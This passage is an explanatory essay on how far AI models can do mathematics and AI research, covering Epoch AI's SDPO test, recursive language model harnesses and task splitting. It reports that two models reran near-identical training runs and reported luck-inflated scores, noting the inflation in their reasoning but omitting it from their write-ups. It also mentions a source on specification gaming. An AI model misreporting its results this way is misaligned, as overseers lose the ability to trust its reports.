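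The derivation involves about ten choices justified by simplicity. If each had five reasonable options, there would be nearly 10 million paths. Before July 2026, nobody knew whether any of them led to a counterexample. Many wrong paths would fail quickly, so the real search might be much smaller. Even so, a derivation that someone wrote after seeing the answer is weak evidence that the problem was easy.

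On both readings, the finished example needs no new kind of mathematics. But neither reading shows how the model found it, so we can't tell whether the model combined known ideas, searched cleverly or did both. Explanations after the fact can also be incomplete. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties to explain which terms appear in the map, but doesn't explain their coefficients.

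### A training method that two models did not find

These two cases are successes that people picked out afterwards. Wood notes that they don't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Daniel Litt points out that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far had come from trying lists of problems and solving some of them. A test with a target chosen in advance is a better guide to how often models succeed.

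*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes such a test by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced it. The researchers gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked it to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

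Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding changes outside the task, and even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported good results that were partly luck. If chance typically moves a score by 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning included the point that this would inflate their scores, but their write-ups included little or nothing about it.

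The search argument explains part of the contrast with mathematics. A solver can check a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in minutes and get a definite answer. Testing a training method takes many hours of computing, and the result is noisy. If a trial took 50 GPU-hours, the whole budget would allow only 60 trials, so the solver would need very good judgement about which ideas to try. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgement among agents' current limitations in open-ended research.

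Models did better on a task with quicker feedback. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, with scores averaged over 200 runs. Fable introduced new ideas, while the older models Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly made small changes such as shortening the training schedule.

But search can't fully explain the failures in Epoch AI's test. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training, and they still fell short of the original result. Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the text of the paper. Knowing the method is like getting a hint that describes the entire plan, so a model that still fails must have trouble carrying out the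 plan. By the account's own standards, one of the necessary skills was missing or unreliable.

### Splitting a long task into familiar calls

Many practical tasks are hard mainly because they are long. Someone can write a program that splits such a task so that the model never has to handle all of it at once. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) study this idea in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. A harness is the program that controls what text a model receives in each call and what happens to its answers.

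In a common design, each call contains the whole history of the task so far. As the history grows, it looks less and less like anything from training. The alternative they favour is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which works like this:

1. The harness keeps the long input in a file instead of putting it in the prompt.
2. A main call to the model writes code that reads parts of the file.
3. The code sends small pieces to fresh calls of the model, each with a short prompt.
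4. The code combines the answers, and the main call sees only the results it asks for.

Suppose a file contains 8,000 questions, and the task is to count those about places. The main call can write a loop that sends the questions to the model in 160 calls of 50 each for labelling, then adds up the results. With 64,000 questions, the same loop makes 1,280 calls, and each looks just like the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues describe such a task as locally in-distribution, meaning every call is familiar even if the task as a whole is not.

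One study used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the model trained on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and was tested on finding more items in texts of 2 to 4 million tokens. When the model used a recursive language model (RLM) harness, which let it run code and make extra model calls, its scores on the long tasks rose closely with its scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster, but its gains carried over poorly to the long ones. A simpler harness that ran code without extra model calls also did well on tasks that ordinary code could mostly handle, such as following links in a graph.

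Three further experiments changed the subject matter between training and testing. In one, the model trained on finding texts with a similar writing style and then had to find similar mathematics problems. In another, it trained on opinions on Twitter and was tested on errors in transcripts of language models. The RLM transferred best in all three. Each test paired the plan from training with a local skill in a combination the model had not seen. This resembles putting a new word into a familiar sentence structure, which was also the easier kind of test in COGS.

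#### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

*The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026), the essay that motivated this work, argues that AI models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. On this view, people underestimate the models because they use them badly, and better ways of splitting tasks would show what the models can do. This is the account of difficulty applied to current models.

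Some of the harness results support it. The table shows average scores on eight harder sets of long tasks.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM harness, RL on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM harness, RL on artificial tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM harness, imitation of worked artificial tasks | – | 58.5 |

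The harness alone raised the stronger model's score by about half but lowered the weaker model's, so a model has to be good enough to use it. The stronger model could also hand work to further calls, but before training it did so in only 43% of its attempts. After learning from worked examples, it did so in 97% and needed about a third as many turns.

The gains in the last two rows relied on help from a more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5. For each benchmark, Claude studied separate samples, worked out a program that could solve such tasks, and wrote artificial tasks that the same program would solve. The Qwen models therefore practised plans that Claude had already selected. RL on the original short tasks, which did not share these plans, raised the stronger Qwen model's average by only 2.4 points.

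The hypothesis could also become impossible to refute, because whenever a model fails, someone can say that a better harness would have succeeded. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to settle on a harness before choosing the tasks, just as they have to settle on a list of skills before looking at a proof.

### Tasks that resist splitting

A model may fail to split a problem into familiar parts even when the split is obvious. Zhang and colleagues selected 87 tasks that their trained model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time, and linked them in chains of four. Each correct answer unlocked the next task, and the model had two attempts at each. By the product rule, the model should have completed at least 90% of the chains, but it completed only 55% because it tried to solve all four tasks within one growing history. Because the researchers selected tasks that the model solved well,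 the 97.5% may be slightly too high, but that would explain only part of the gap. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered success to 47%, while training on examples of such handoffs raised it to 78%.

Splitting other tasks helps little because the individual judgements are hard, so each call is unreliable. When searching a large collection for similar mathematics problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 15.6 alone and between 13.5 and 20.0 in the RLM harness, whatever its training. Splitting can also do harm when the whole input fits in one prompt. On ExpertLongBench, where inputs are about 31,000 tokens long, the harness lowered the same model's score from 58.2 to 53.1 without training, although training raised it to 71.2.

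Tasks are hardest to divide when their choices depend on each other. Tsimerman lists several such choices in the unit distance problem: how large the primes should be, how large a region to take points from and how completely the primes should split. More splitting gives more unit distances but makes a suitable number field harder to build. A separate call that chose only the size of the primes would have no right answer, because the right size depends on the rest of the design.

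Once the design is settled, such a problem becomes much easier to divide into parts. Alon and colleagues build their version of the proof around two lemmas, one about placing the points and one about finding enough numbers of size 1, and a reader can check each separately. The model's reasoning seems to have followed a similar course. According to Shankar, the model ran quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics and worked methodically only after it reached the crucial one.
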